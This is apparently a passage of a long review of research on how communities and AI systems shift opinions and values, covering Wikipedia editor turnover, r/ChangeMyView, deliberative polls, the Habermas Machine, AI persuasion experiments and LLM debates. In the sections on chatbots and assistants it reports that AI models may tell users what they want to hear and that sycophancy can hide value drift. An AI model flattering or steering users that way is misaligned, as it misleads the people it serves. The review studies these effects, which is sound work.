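Steinsson (2023), in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, traced this change in 63 articles on subjects that people have linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism. He took each article's lead (the opening summary) as it stood at the end of each year from 2001 to 2020 and placed it in one of five categories.

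| Category | How the lead treats the fringe view |
|---|---|
| Fringe normalization | Presents it as legitimate, without criticism |
| Teach the controversy | Presents it as one side of a live dispute |
| False balance | Stresses the critics' expertise, but gives supporters room to rebut them |
| Identification of the fringe view | Makes clear that the experts overwhelmingly reject it, but still gives it some space |
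| Proactive fringe-busting | States as fact that it is wrong, and explains why |

Older articles tended to start near the top of this table and move down, while newer ones tended to start further down. None of the 63 articles moved up. The article on homeopathy, for example, at first described what advocates and critics believed without favoring either. By 2020, its first line described homeopathy as pseudoscientific.

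Wikipedia's neutrality rule remained in force throughout. It requires articles to represent the significant views in reliable sources fairly and in proportion, but people can disagree about which sources are reliable and how much space a minority view deserves. Larry Sanger, the co-founder who wrote the rule, wanted articles to describe controversies without taking sides.

Steinsson divides the editors who fought over the rule's meaning into two camps. The "anti-fringe" camp wanted to rely on scientific studies and reputable newspapers, and to state well-supported findings as fact. The "pro-fringe" camp wanted to present contested findings as somebody's opinion and to use a wider range of sources, partly because its members thought academics and leading newspapers were biased.

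The anti-fringe camp won several early disputes. In cases about climate change (2005) and pseudoscience (2006), the Arbitration Committee mostly punished pro-fringe editors, officially for their conduct. Between 2005 and 2008, a fairly small group of experienced editors, many of them anti-fringe, wrote guidelines on reliable sources, fringe theories and medical sources.

Each victory made the next one easier. Experienced editors know the rules and are more likely to become administrators, so a camp that loses its veterans loses influence. The larger camp also has an advantage because Wikipedia limits how often one person can reverse other people's edits. Several editors can take turns removing a passage, but a single opponent who keeps restoring it will exceed the limit.

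Departures can change a decision even if nobody changes their mind. A change on Wikipedia usually needs support from about two-thirds of the editors who discuss it. Suppose 60 editors vote to ban a newspaper as a source and 40 vote against. The proposal fails. If half of the opponents then leave, the same proposal gets 60 votes out of 80, or 75%, and passes. Steinsson thinks something like this happened in 2017, when editors voted to stop using the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, as a source for facts. Earlier discussions had not produced enough support for a ban, but by 2017 many of the people who had blocked one had left. Editors banned 38 more sources over the next four years.

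Some pro-fringe editors kept fighting until they were banned, some left or edited less, and others adapted to the new standards. To check whether this happened beyond the 63 articles, Steinsson sampled contested votes on fringe topics and looked up what had happened to the voters. Pro-fringe voters had disappeared at a higher rate than those on the other side.

He found little evidence that the shift happened because editors changed their minds, since many in both camps voted the same way for years. He also doesn't think newcomers caused it, because established editors either taught them the prevailing interpretation or drove them away. Donald Trump's election and the Brexit referendum came too late to explain the shift, which was well under way before 2016.

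### Was this correction, selection or a takeover?

The change happened mainly by selection, and selection can favour either side of an argument. Steinsson notes that Croatian Wikipedia had the same core rules but ended up publishing pseudohistory. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2023), a review of his study, points out that selection also favours the less liberal side in some of his other examples, such as the suggestion that authoritarian governments in the European Union become more stable when dissatisfied citizens emigrate.

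We need evidence from outside the community to decide whether the result was also a correction. There is plenty for homeopathy, because medical researchers with no connection to Wikipedia have tested its remedies and found no good evidence that they work better than a placebo. Judged against that research, the new article is more accurate than the old one. Wikipedia's list of reliable sources can't serve as the standard, because the winning camp helped to write it.

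The political part of the change is much harder to judge. Steinsson describes the pro-fringe camp as more supportive of "conspiracy theories, pseudoscience, and conservatism". The Signpost objects that he gives little justification for including conservatism. An editor who rejected homeopathy but thought the articles on abortion leaned left would not fit neatly into either camp. The guide *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* warns researchers against treating one set of editors as normal and the others as aberrant, and Steinsson comes close to this with his labels.

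The choice of articles may also make the trend look more uniform than it was. An idea that experts dismissed in 2005 but had accepted by 2020 would probably not appear on a list of fringe topics. Yet such ideas would be the best test of whether Wikipedia's editors can also correct the opposite mistake of rejecting something true. Another problem is that Steinsson identified some members of the camps from disciplinary proceedings, where people who later received bans are likely to appear. His sample of votes largely avoids this problem. He published his coding of the articles but not his classification of individual editors, so other researchers can't easily check that classification.

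Attempts to measure political bias independently run into a similar difficulty. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites earlier research in which Wikipedia's language about public figures was somewhat more negative for those on the right than for those on the left. This could be bias, or the two groups could have differed in how much criticism they deserved. The paper also describes a comparison of Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI, in which both mostly framed subjects in left-leaning ways, Grokipedia somewhat less so. A comparison like this measures how far apart the two encyclopedias are, but to measure how biased either one is, someone still has to decide what counts as neutral.

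The anti-fringe editors did not capture Wikipedia as the Croatian group did. Their opponents could vote in the same discussions, and the community elected the arbitrators. Still, the winners gained a lasting advantage. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for 'Canvassing'*, which summarises an article from the news site 404 Media, reports that editors indefinitely banned Sanger in 2026 for urging his followers outside Wikipedia to influence its content. Sanger says the ban proves that Wikipedia suppresses ideological diversity. Editors say he was trying to sway internal decisions and had ignored a warning. A rule against recruiting outsiders helps prevent capture, but it also makes it harder for a minority to regain lost members.

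On scientific subjects, then, selection produced a real correction. On political subjects, nobody has shown that it did, though it may have.

### Do biased editors moderate or leave?

*Ideological Segregation among Online Collaborators* (Greenstein, Gu and Zhu, 2016) allows a more direct comparison between learning and leaving. It covers 70,305 articles on American politics and the 2.9 million people who had contributed to them by January 2011. The researchers scored each article's slant, from Democratic to Republican, by its language. They scored each contributor's slant by how far, on average, that person's edits moved articles in one direction or the other.

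Contributors with a slant were on average 8% more likely to edit articles that leaned the other way than articles that shared their leaning. Contributors also became less biased over time, especially those who worked on the most biased articles. But the way slant was measured may produce some of this pattern. Someone with no political leaning who removes Democratic slant from articles will score as a Republican, and so will seem drawn to the other side's articles.

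*Ideology and Composition Among an Online Crowd* (2021), a later paper by the same researchers, attributes 80% to 90% of Wikipedia's shift toward more moderate content to changes in who was contributing, as biased people came to contribute less. It attributes the rest to biased people moderating their contributions. Meeting extreme opponents seemed to encourage both. The researchers cautiously suggest that managers who want balanced content should let the most biased contributors leave, if more moderate people can replace them.

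That is useful advice for producing an encyclopedia article, but it means a neutral article is weak evidence that the people who argued over it came to agree. Even the remaining 10% to 20% may not come from editors changing their minds, because editors learn which edits survive, and a committed partisan may write more cautiously without becoming less partisan.

Pavalanathan, Han and Eisenstein (2018), in *Mind Your POV*, tested whether enforcing Wikipedia's neutrality rule teaches people to write neutrally. Editors can place a notice on an article warning that its neutrality is disputed. For roughly 1,700 articles with such a notice, the researchers compared up to 40 versions from before it appeared with 40 from afterwards. They counted words from ten lists associated with biased language, such as hedges ("seems"), strongly subjective words ("dishonor"), and Wikipedia's own list of words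 to use with care.

After the notice appeared, biased language declined relative to its earlier trend on nine of the ten lists. The estimated change after 40 versions ranged from about 2% to 9%. The study had no comparison group of similar articles without a notice. Editors presumably add notices when an article is unusually biased, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. However, the study covered only articles that still had their notices when the researchers collected the data, so it left out disputes editors had already resolved, where the improvements may have been larger.

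The results for individual editors were weaker. Pavalanathan and colleagues studied 4,378 editors whose wording someone else had corrected for neutrality, comparing their last 40 edits before the correction with their first 40 afterwards. Use of negative words fell by 13.5%, and use of words from three other lists also fell significantly, but there was no significant decline for the remaining six lists, including Wikipedia's own. They conclude that correction improves articles but does little to change editors' habits. This slightly understates the four declines, though those could also partly reflect editors returning to normal after an unusually biased spell.

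Corrections might have little effect because Wikipedia does not directly notify people when someone rewrites their sentences, so many may never have noticed. But discussing the correction with the editor made hardly any difference to their later wording. Experienced editors used less biased language than inexperienced ones on eight of the ten lists, but this could be because people learn or because those who write in a biased way tend to leave.

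All these word counts measure style. A writer can make a dictator look good in neutral words by leaving out his prisons, so neutral wording is weak evidence of fairness and even weaker evidence of a change in values.

A rule change can sometimes alter how existing members behave. On X's Community Notes, volunteers write and rate notes that correct or add context to posts. The system used to decide by majority which notes were helpful, but later required agreement between contributors who had sometimes disagreed in the past. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compares the periods before and after the switch. Contributors who rated notes in both periods became modestly more selective, but the arrival of new contributors partly hid this change in the overall figures. Turnover can therefore hide a change in existing members' behaviour, as well as create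 the appearance of one. Although X imposed the new rule, the rule favoured neither political side.

### Do politically mixed groups write better articles?

Political disagreement can help a community, even if articles become more moderate mainly because biased people leave. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, the best-known study of the question, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) found this after examining more than 230,000 English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They estimated each editor's politics on a scale from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), based on how much text the person had added to articles about American conservatism compared with articles about American liberalism. They measured an article's polarization as the variance of its editors' scores, or how spread out the scores were.

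More polarized groups produced higher-quality articles, even after the researchers controlled for article length, the number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience. A one-unit rise in polarization multiplied the odds of a higher quality rating by about 18.6 for politics, 2.1 for social issues and 1.9 for science.

The first of these figures is large because it is for a full-unit increase in variance, from a group whose members all have the same score to one divided evenly between the two extremes. Among all editors of political articles, the variance was only 0.04. If the statistical model used the variance without rescaling it, a rise of 0.04 would increase the odds by about 12% for politics and 3% for the other two subjects, a modest but worthwhile effect.

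The groups' discussions suggest how mixed politics might help. Polarized groups argued more, but less abusively. They discussed a narrower range of topics in more varied language and appealed more often to Wikipedia's policies. Editors surveyed described much worse experiences when one person tried to correct an article controlled by a like-minded group. These conflicts often ended in bans. Kharazian and colleagues connect the finding to the political balance among Serbian Wikipedia's editors.

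Mixed politics may not have caused the higher quality. Editors chose which articles to work on, and people who choose to work with opponents may be unusually patient. Good articles might also attract a wider range of editors. The quality ratings came from an algorithm that used features of the text and did not measure whether an article was true or fair. It assigned articles to the correct one of six quality classes 63% of the time and was within one class 91% of the time.

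The measure of editors' politics is also weak. In the version published in 2019, Shi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.35 with party affiliation, based on 28 Americans, and of 0.25 with self-described ideology, based on 41. The measure assumes that people mostly write about their own side. But Greenstein and colleagues found that slanted editors are drawn to articles that lean the other way, so some of the apparent conservatives may be liberals who edit articles about conservatism to dispute them. An article's group of editors might then be less mixed than it looks.

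These results may seem to conflict with Steinsson's account of articles that improved after one camp had largely left. Perhaps political disagreement helps when both sides accept the same standards of evidence. A liberal and a conservative who both trust official statistics can improve an article on unemployment together. If one of them thinks the statistics are fake, neither has a way to persuade the other. None of these studies tested this explanation.

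### Changing minds on r/ChangeMyView

Unlike Wikipedia's editors, who argue to finish an article, members of the subreddit r/ChangeMyView argue to change each other's minds. Someone posts an opinion they are willing to reconsider, and others reply with arguments against it. If a comment changes the poster's view, the poster awards its author a "delta", named after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for change. Deltas are among the few public records that show who changed their mind, when, and in response to which argument.

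Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, studied deltas awarded between January 2013 and May 2015. They chose 10,181 posts on subjects where values were likely to matter, and looked only at exchanges between the original poster and one other person. Of the users in these exchanges, 91.3% never received a delta.

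The researchers used a language model to label the values in each comment, from a list of 19 that psychologists use to compare people and cultures. These include personal achievement, tradition and concern for all people. They then measured how far apart the two participants were on the values both had mentioned.

They first took 135 posts whose authors had awarded a delta in at least one conversation but not in another. This was a good choice because it compares successful and unsuccessful attempts to change the same person's mind about the same opinion. The distance between the participants' values in the opening exchange did not significantly predict success, but the distance over the whole conversation did. Each increase of one standard deviation in that distance went with about 32% lower odds of a delta.

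A second test compared the values that 704 commenters usually expressed elsewhere with those in the original post. Commenters whose usual values were closer to the poster's were slightly more successful. The odds of success were about 8% lower for each standard deviation of extra distance. Successful commenters did not depart further than others from the values they usually expressed. People who had earned three or more deltas did not differ significantly from those who had earned none in how close they usually were to posters or in how much they adapted, but they had taken part in more conversations.

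Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh suggest that persuasive commenters increasingly emphasise values the poster already holds. For example, someone arguing for free school meals might talk about fairness if the poster cares about equality, and about hard-working families if the poster cares about tradition. This fits experiments on political messages, in which conservatives and moderates supported left-wing economic policies more when researchers presented them in terms of patriotism, family and tradition. People rarely tailor their arguments this way unprompted, even when offered a cash prize for being persuasive.

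But the results could also mean that the poster moved towards the commenter. The later measurement covers the whole conversation, including whatever the poster wrote while conceding. A person who has just accepted an argument will probably repeat some of its values, so the match could be a result of persuasion rather than a cause. Successful conversations were also longer (3.8 comments on average, against 2.6), and the researchers did not adjust for length because they thought it might be part of how persuasion works.

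These posters are unusual because they asked to have their minds changed. A delta also doesn't show whether the new view lasted or whether a value changed. Suppose someone supports rent control because they care about poor tenants, then drops it after reading that it reduces the supply of housing. They deserve credit for listening, but they still care about poor tenants. If commenters do succeed mainly by appealing to values the poster already has, then many deltas probably mark new conclusions drawn from unchanged values.

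### Priorities on LessWrong and in effective altruism

LessWrong, a forum founded in 2009, aims to help people reason better. Members of the effective altruism movement, which has its own forum, try to work out how to do the most good. Both communities encourage people to say publicly when they have changed their minds, and both have surveyed their members repeatedly. LessWrong's surveys have covered politics, moral theories and the likelihood of various catastrophes. In effective altruism's surveys, members have given higher priority to reducing the risks from advanced AI since the mid-2010s, and global poverty has lost much of its clear lead.

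As on any forum, yearly averages can't show whether members changed their minds or the membership changed. People who were already worried about AI may have been more likely to join as the movement grew, and people who cared mainly about poverty may have left. Asking respondents whether their priorities have changed helps, but they may misremember.

Even if everyone who changed priorities had been a member throughout, their values might not have changed. A person who always wanted to save as many lives as possible could switch from malaria to AI because AI systems had become more capable. Someone else might switch after coming to believe that people living centuries from now matter as much as people alive today. The first person changed a factual belief and the second changed a value, but both would give the same new answer on a survey about causes. Influential organisations and donors in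 the movement also argued for work on AI, so the shift was not entirely unguided.

Members might think good reasoning led to the new priorities, and they might be right. Researchers can test part of the case by measuring what AI systems can do and how many deaths a mosquito net prevents, but no measurement can establish how much weight to give future generations.

### What can check a moral conclusion?

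The clearest case of self-correction comes from Wikipedia, a community that relies on outside experts for its facts and tries to leave moral questions to its readers. Its editors could correct the article on homeopathy because people outside the community had done the experiments, so the editors only had to agree on whom to believe. They also avoid most moral questions. An article on euthanasia, for example, can explain the law and the main arguments without deciding whether euthanasia is wrong.

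Communities can check their moral views to some extent. Many of these views depend on facts, such as whether fish feel pain, and a community that gets these facts right removes one source of moral error. Members can also look for inconsistencies, such as condemning cruelty to dogs but accepting the same treatment of pigs. But consistency alone doesn't determine which view to change, since someone could resolve this inconsistency by caring more about pigs or less about dogs.

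People who say that a community's values have improved are usually judging by their own values. The same problem affects Yudkowsky's view that humanity's moral ideas have improved greatly over thousands of years. Hardly anyone now doubts that abolishing slavery was right, and there are strong arguments that it was. But any population whose values have changed will tend to prefer its new values, so its approval is poor evidence that they are better.

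## Does AI assistance change how groups deliberate?

Deliberative polls are a useful standard for judging what AI adds to a discussion because they have what most forum discussions lack: a timetable, a briefing, and someone responsible for giving each side a fair hearing.

### How deliberative polls work

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random, representative sample of the public about a list of policy proposals. The participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small moderated groups, and question experts who disagree with one another. Afterwards they answer the original questions again. Since the same people answer both times, a change in the average comes from participants changing their minds rather than from a change in who is answering.

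*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used results from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, each with between 393 and 962 participants. Together, the polls covered 65 proposals about taxes, benefits, voting, energy and AI chatbots. After deliberation, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and opinions overall became slightly less spread out. Like-minded groups in laboratories tend to become more extreme when they talk, and the random mix of participants in the polls is probably one reason for the difference. The topic also matters, because deliberative polls tend to reduce polarization more on complicated policy questions than on symbolic ones tied to people's identities.

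These polls measure opinions about policy, which can change while values stay the same. The figures also compare answers from before and after the event, so they don't show whether the changes lasted.

*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) points out that a deliberative poll describes a hypothetical public that has studied the question. The real public has not read the briefing and may reject the result. Participants also choose among options written in advance, so the poll can't reveal a solution the organisers didn't think of.

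### AI as a mediator

The best-known attempt to automate part of this process is the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports experiments on it with 5,734 participants.

Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning statements. Members rank these and criticise the one they like best. The system then writes revised statements, and the members vote again.

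Participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants often changed their views during the process, and groups ended less divided than they began.

Changes in members' own views are better evidence of agreement than their approval of a statement. A group might unanimously endorse the statement that well-informed young people deserve more say in politics while half its members still oppose votes at 16. A system that selects statements by predicted approval could easily favour vague ones.

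Several of the developers reassess the system in Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, and report that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. This makes the voting rule important. Suppose three people would rate statement A at 9, 9 and 2 out of 10, and statement B at 6 each. A averages higher (6.7 against 6), but B would win under a rule that protects the least satisfied person. The Habermas Machine uses rankings, so it would choose A, which two of the three prefer. Tessler and colleagues note that a system based on strength of feeling would reward people for exaggerating.

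The system's first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, but after members criticized them, it gave the minority extra weight. Some people might consider this fairer, but whoever designs the system has to decide whether to do this. The predictions could also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, in which case the system would miscount their votes.

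Tessler and colleagues think the main advantage of AI mediation is that it is quick and can serve many people, not that it is better than a human mediator. They contrast it with the public consultations that changed how the United States allocates donated kidneys, which took 20 years. A round with the Habermas Machine takes about 15 minutes per question. However, drafting statements probably did not take up most of the 20 years. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in deliberation. Members of the experimental groups exchanged opinions through the machine, so they had little chance to form such relationships.

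### Preparing people to disagree

AI can also help people think before a discussion and then take no part in it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one policy by text: work requirements for Medicaid, police use of live facial recognition, or ending federal funding for public broadcasting.

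Before the discussion, each participant spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Its instructions were to stay neutral and keep its replies short. Others wrote answers to similar questions alone, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

The groups that had used the chatbot then had better discussions, as measured by how much they gave reasons, respected other people's arguments and looked for common ground. About 62% of them scored above the median video group, where 50% would mean no difference. The benefit appeared in groups with members on both sides of the issue, but not in one-sided groups. Writing alone didn't improve the discussion. It also left people with slightly more extreme positions than watching the video did, which fits Brauer and colleagues' finding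 that people become more extreme by repeating their own views.

The language model behind the chatbot also scored the participants' discussions, so the scores may overstate the improvement if people picked up the chatbot's way of arguing. Li and colleagues did check a sample of 108 messages by hand.

The better discussions did not lead people to different conclusions. Over the session, opinions moved in the same direction and by about the same amount in all three conditions (0.73 to 0.79 points on a seven-point scale). The chatbot mainly affected when people changed their answers. Before the discussion, 30% of chatbot users had changed theirs, compared with 17% of those who watched the video, who then changed more during the discussion. The similar overall shifts are reassuring for anyone worried that the chatbot was steering people, but they also suggest that good discussion and changed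 opinions are largely separate goals.

### Rewarding agreement between opponents

On X's Community Notes, an algorithm decides which of the volunteers' notes appear, so it can influence a community without writing any notes itself. At the end of February 2022, the program switched from majority voting to requiring agreement between people who usually disagree, as described earlier.

The new rule uses an equation to predict how a person will rate a note:

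predicted rating = average rating + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The algorithm estimates the positions from people's past ratings, without data on anyone's politics. Multiplying these positions accounts for partisan approval, and any remaining approval counts towards the note's helpfulness. A note appears if its helpfulness is at least 0.40.

Suppose the average rating is 0.3, everyone is equally generous, and raters belong to two camps, with positions of 1 and −1. Ninety people from one camp rate a note 1 (helpful), and ten from the other rate it 0. Under the old rule, the note would have appeared, because 90% approval is above the 84% required. Under the new one, a helpfulness of 0.2 and a position of 0.5 explain the ratings perfectly, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 is 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 is 0. The note therefore stays hidden. If both camps had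 rated it 1, its helpfulness would be 0.7. (The real algorithm also penalises large estimates, which this example ignores.)

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* compares the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it. Contributors' estimated positions had formed two distinct camps, and the camps gradually became less distinct. The same happened among people who rated notes in both periods, so turnover can't be the whole explanation. X had explained the new rule in a banner in the rating tool, so contributors had a chance to adapt to it.

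Negative relationships between contributors rose from 32% to 39% of all clear relationships, but negative ratings followed camp lines less closely. The researchers suggest this may be because newcomers had to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that matched the eventual consensus, and it is easier to spot an obvious flaw in a note than to check its sources.

The study had no comparison group, and the number of people rating notes doubled between the two periods, so other changes on the platform may have contributed. Contributors may also have learned what gets a note approved without becoming any less partisan. Independent evaluators gave the later notes higher scores on average, but with only 80 notes from each period, the difference could have been due to chance.

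### Does a chatbot move people the way deliberation does?

Hewitt and colleagues collected the deliberative polls' results to compare them with the effects of talking to a chatbot. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to talk to one of six AI models. Three-quarters discussed some of the 65 proposals, and the rest talked about travel. None of the models had instructions to persuade anyone.

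The average opinion on each proposal tended to move in the same direction as it had in the deliberative polls. The group that talked about travel showed no such pattern, so the policy discussions probably caused it. About 44% of those who discussed policy said that the conversation had changed their views. The pattern also held for the 31 of the 65 proposals that do not concern how chatbots should behave, a subject on which a chatbot is hardly a neutral source.

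The conversations did not reproduce the polls' effect on polarization. The gap between Democrats and Republicans stayed about the same, and opinions became slightly more spread out. That increase was not significantly larger than in the travel group, so it is safer to conclude that the chatbots failed to bring people together than that they drove them apart. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, whereas a stranger from the other party would not, but they did not test this.

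A match with deliberative polls is also only as reassuring as the polls themselves. Hewitt and colleagues chose them as a standard because people who disagree about policy can still agree that the procedure is fair. But a fair procedure can lead people to a mistaken conclusion, and a chatbot that moved opinions in the same direction would spread that mistake.

### What happens when AI tries to persuade?

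AI systems instructed to persuade have much larger effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems and people arguing for the same British policies in text conversations. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the change with the change after an unrelated chat.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the policy, in points |
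|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The researchers gave the debaters, who included four world champions, many advantages. The debaters chose the policies, had paid time to prepare, and could win up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at each point in their earlier conversations. Of the people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

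The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters needed about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Organisers of a deliberation could therefore reduce the advantage by limiting how much an AI may write, although it could still be as persuasive as a coached world champion debater.

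In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate to Save the Children.

The effect differs between AI models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. But Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable differences between models that had no instructions to persuade. If this holds more generally, the choice of model matters most when someone is using it to persuade others.

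Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that tailoring AI messages to the reader, or letting people talk with the AI, added little to the effect of a single generic message, so a long, personal conversation may not be necessary to change opinions. They also found that AI messages could make people's opinions more moderate without reliably making them more willing to respect their opponents' democratic rights. Members of a group can therefore move closer on policy and still want to exclude one another.

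### How long do the effects last?

Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes, so they can't show whether anyone's values changed in a lasting way. A few followed people for longer.

In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told an AI to either strengthen or weaken people's views on subjects such as housing and immigration. Attempts to weaken views made people less confident in them for up to 21 days, but attempts to strengthen views had no detectable effect. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people talk with an AI that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is good evidence that a short conversation can have a lasting effect on factual beliefs, but the experiment didn't test values.

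Months of daily conversation might have a larger effect, but people might also get used to an AI's arguments and stop paying attention to them.

| Study | Time with the AI or under the new rule | When researchers last measured the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 7 minutes, then a group discussion | At the end of a session of about 30 minutes |
| Hewitt and colleagues | About 10 minutes | After the conversation |
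| Hackenburg and colleagues | About 14 minutes | After the conversation |
| *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* | About 15 minutes per question | After the deliberation |
| *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* | Conversations of several turns | Up to 21 days later |
| Costello and colleagues | A brief conversation | At least 2 months later |
| *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* | 7 months | During those 7 months |

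None of these studies followed people for years. They also measured opinions, confidence or behaviour, rather than what people care about most.

### Could assistants slow down value change?

If people use the same AI assistant every day for many years, and it learns what they valued in the past and keeps acting on that, it could make them slower to change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) explores this possibility with a model related to the opinion models described earlier. Its evidence comes from equations and simulations, not from real users.

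Each simulated person has an assistant with its own picture of the person's values. Meanwhile, society changes, and so do the values that would serve the person best. In a version with one user and no random variation, two rules apply at every step:

- The user's values change by α × (assistant's picture − user's values) + *w* × (best values − user's values).
- The assistant's picture changes by λ × (user's values − assistant's picture).

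Here α is the strength of the assistant's influence, *w* is how quickly the user learns from society, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture.

If the best values move at a steady speed, the user always lags behind them, and the assistant multiplies this lag by 1 + α/λ. When α and λ are both 0.1, the researchers' default, the lag is twice what it would be without an assistant. If α is 0.5 and λ is still 0.1, it is six times as large.

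In these equations, the distance between the user's values and the assistant's picture of them does not depend on α, so a very influential assistant seems to understand its user as well as a less influential one does. The user keeps trusting it and may not notice that both are falling further behind. Sycophancy makes this worse by hiding the differences that do exist.

A sudden change in society has a similar result. Without an assistant, and with *w* at its default of 0.05, the user covers 90% of the distance to the new best values in about 45 steps. With an assistant, and with α at 0.5 and λ at 0.1, it takes about 285. Tomašev and colleagues describe this as value lock-in, but "delay" would be more accurate for the basic equations, because the user and the assistant both eventually reach the best values once society stops changing. A long delay could still do permanent damage if people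 make an irreversible decision before it ends.

When the researchers let society's norms depend partly on what people already valued, users who were slow to change also slowed change in society. In another version, where all assistants were also drawn towards values chosen by their developer, different subcultures became more alike.

Two possible remedies are for assistants to update their picture of the user faster, or to reduce their influence whenever the user has fallen behind. The second would require an assistant to know which values are best at the moment, and Tomašev and colleagues admit that a real system would have to rely on indirect signs. An assistant that could reliably identify the best values would have solved most of the problem that long deliberation is supposed to solve.

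The model also assumes that society is moving in the right direction. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this can be false, for instance when a society is abandoning human rights, and that an assistant which held people to their earlier values might then protect them. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so the model can show that assistants slow change but not whether that is bad.

Nobody has measured α for real assistants. The finding that AI could not strengthen people's existing views is weak evidence that α is small. However, the experiment did not test whether an assistant could slow someone's change of mind without making them more confident in their old view.

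### Can groups of AI systems deliberate for us?

Some proposals, including Leike's simulated citizens, would have AI systems do part of the deliberating, but groups of AI systems can have social dynamics of their own. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play a naming game similar to the one Centola and colleagues used with people. The models settled on shared conventions without central direction, and groups could develop a strong preference for one name even when the individual models had none. Testing each model alone would therefore not reveal how a group will behave.

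*Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) examined moral questions instead of names. Three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) debated in pairs about 1,000 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a subreddit where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. The study used posts on which commenters had disagreed most. Both models in a pair gave their verdicts at the same time. If they disagreed, they read each other's reasons and gave verdicts again, for up to four rounds.

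GPT changed its first verdict on 3.1% of the dilemmas when it debated Claude and on 0.6% when it debated Gemini. Claude and Gemini changed theirs on 28% to 41%, depending on the opponent. These percentages understate how often the models changed their verdicts when they disagreed, because they include dilemmas on which the models agreed immediately. GPT and Claude disagreed at first on only 339 of the 1,000 dilemmas. Claude changed its verdict on 282 of these, or about five out of six, and GPT on 31. Much of the eventual agreement therefore came from one model being less likely to change its verdict than the other, as in opinion-averaging models in which one person never changes their opinion.

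But GPT stuck to its verdicts only when both models answered at once. When they took turns, they agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time if GPT answered after Claude, but only about 40% of the time if GPT answered first. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen asked the models to give more weight to consensus, GPT also changed its verdict five times as often against Claude and eighteen times as often against Gemini.

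When the models first disagreed and then reached agreement, their explanations also came to mention more of the same values. Shared values may have helped them agree, or a model that adopts another's verdict may also adopt its reasons. Another language model labelled the values based on what the models wrote, so the labels are poor evidence of anything like a conviction.

The researchers ran each debate only once, and developers have since replaced all three models with much more capable ones, which may behave differently. Designers would need to rerun the same deliberation with different speaking orders, instructions and models before relying on simulated citizens. If the verdict changed, it would reflect the designers' choices at least as much as the values of the people the simulation was meant to represent.

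## How far does the evidence carry over, and what does it imply for the proposals?

A planned deliberation would differ from a forum in who takes part, whether they can leave and how much depends on the result. Some of these differences probably make forums turn out worse than a planned deliberation would, and others make them turn out better.

### Is a forum a fair test?

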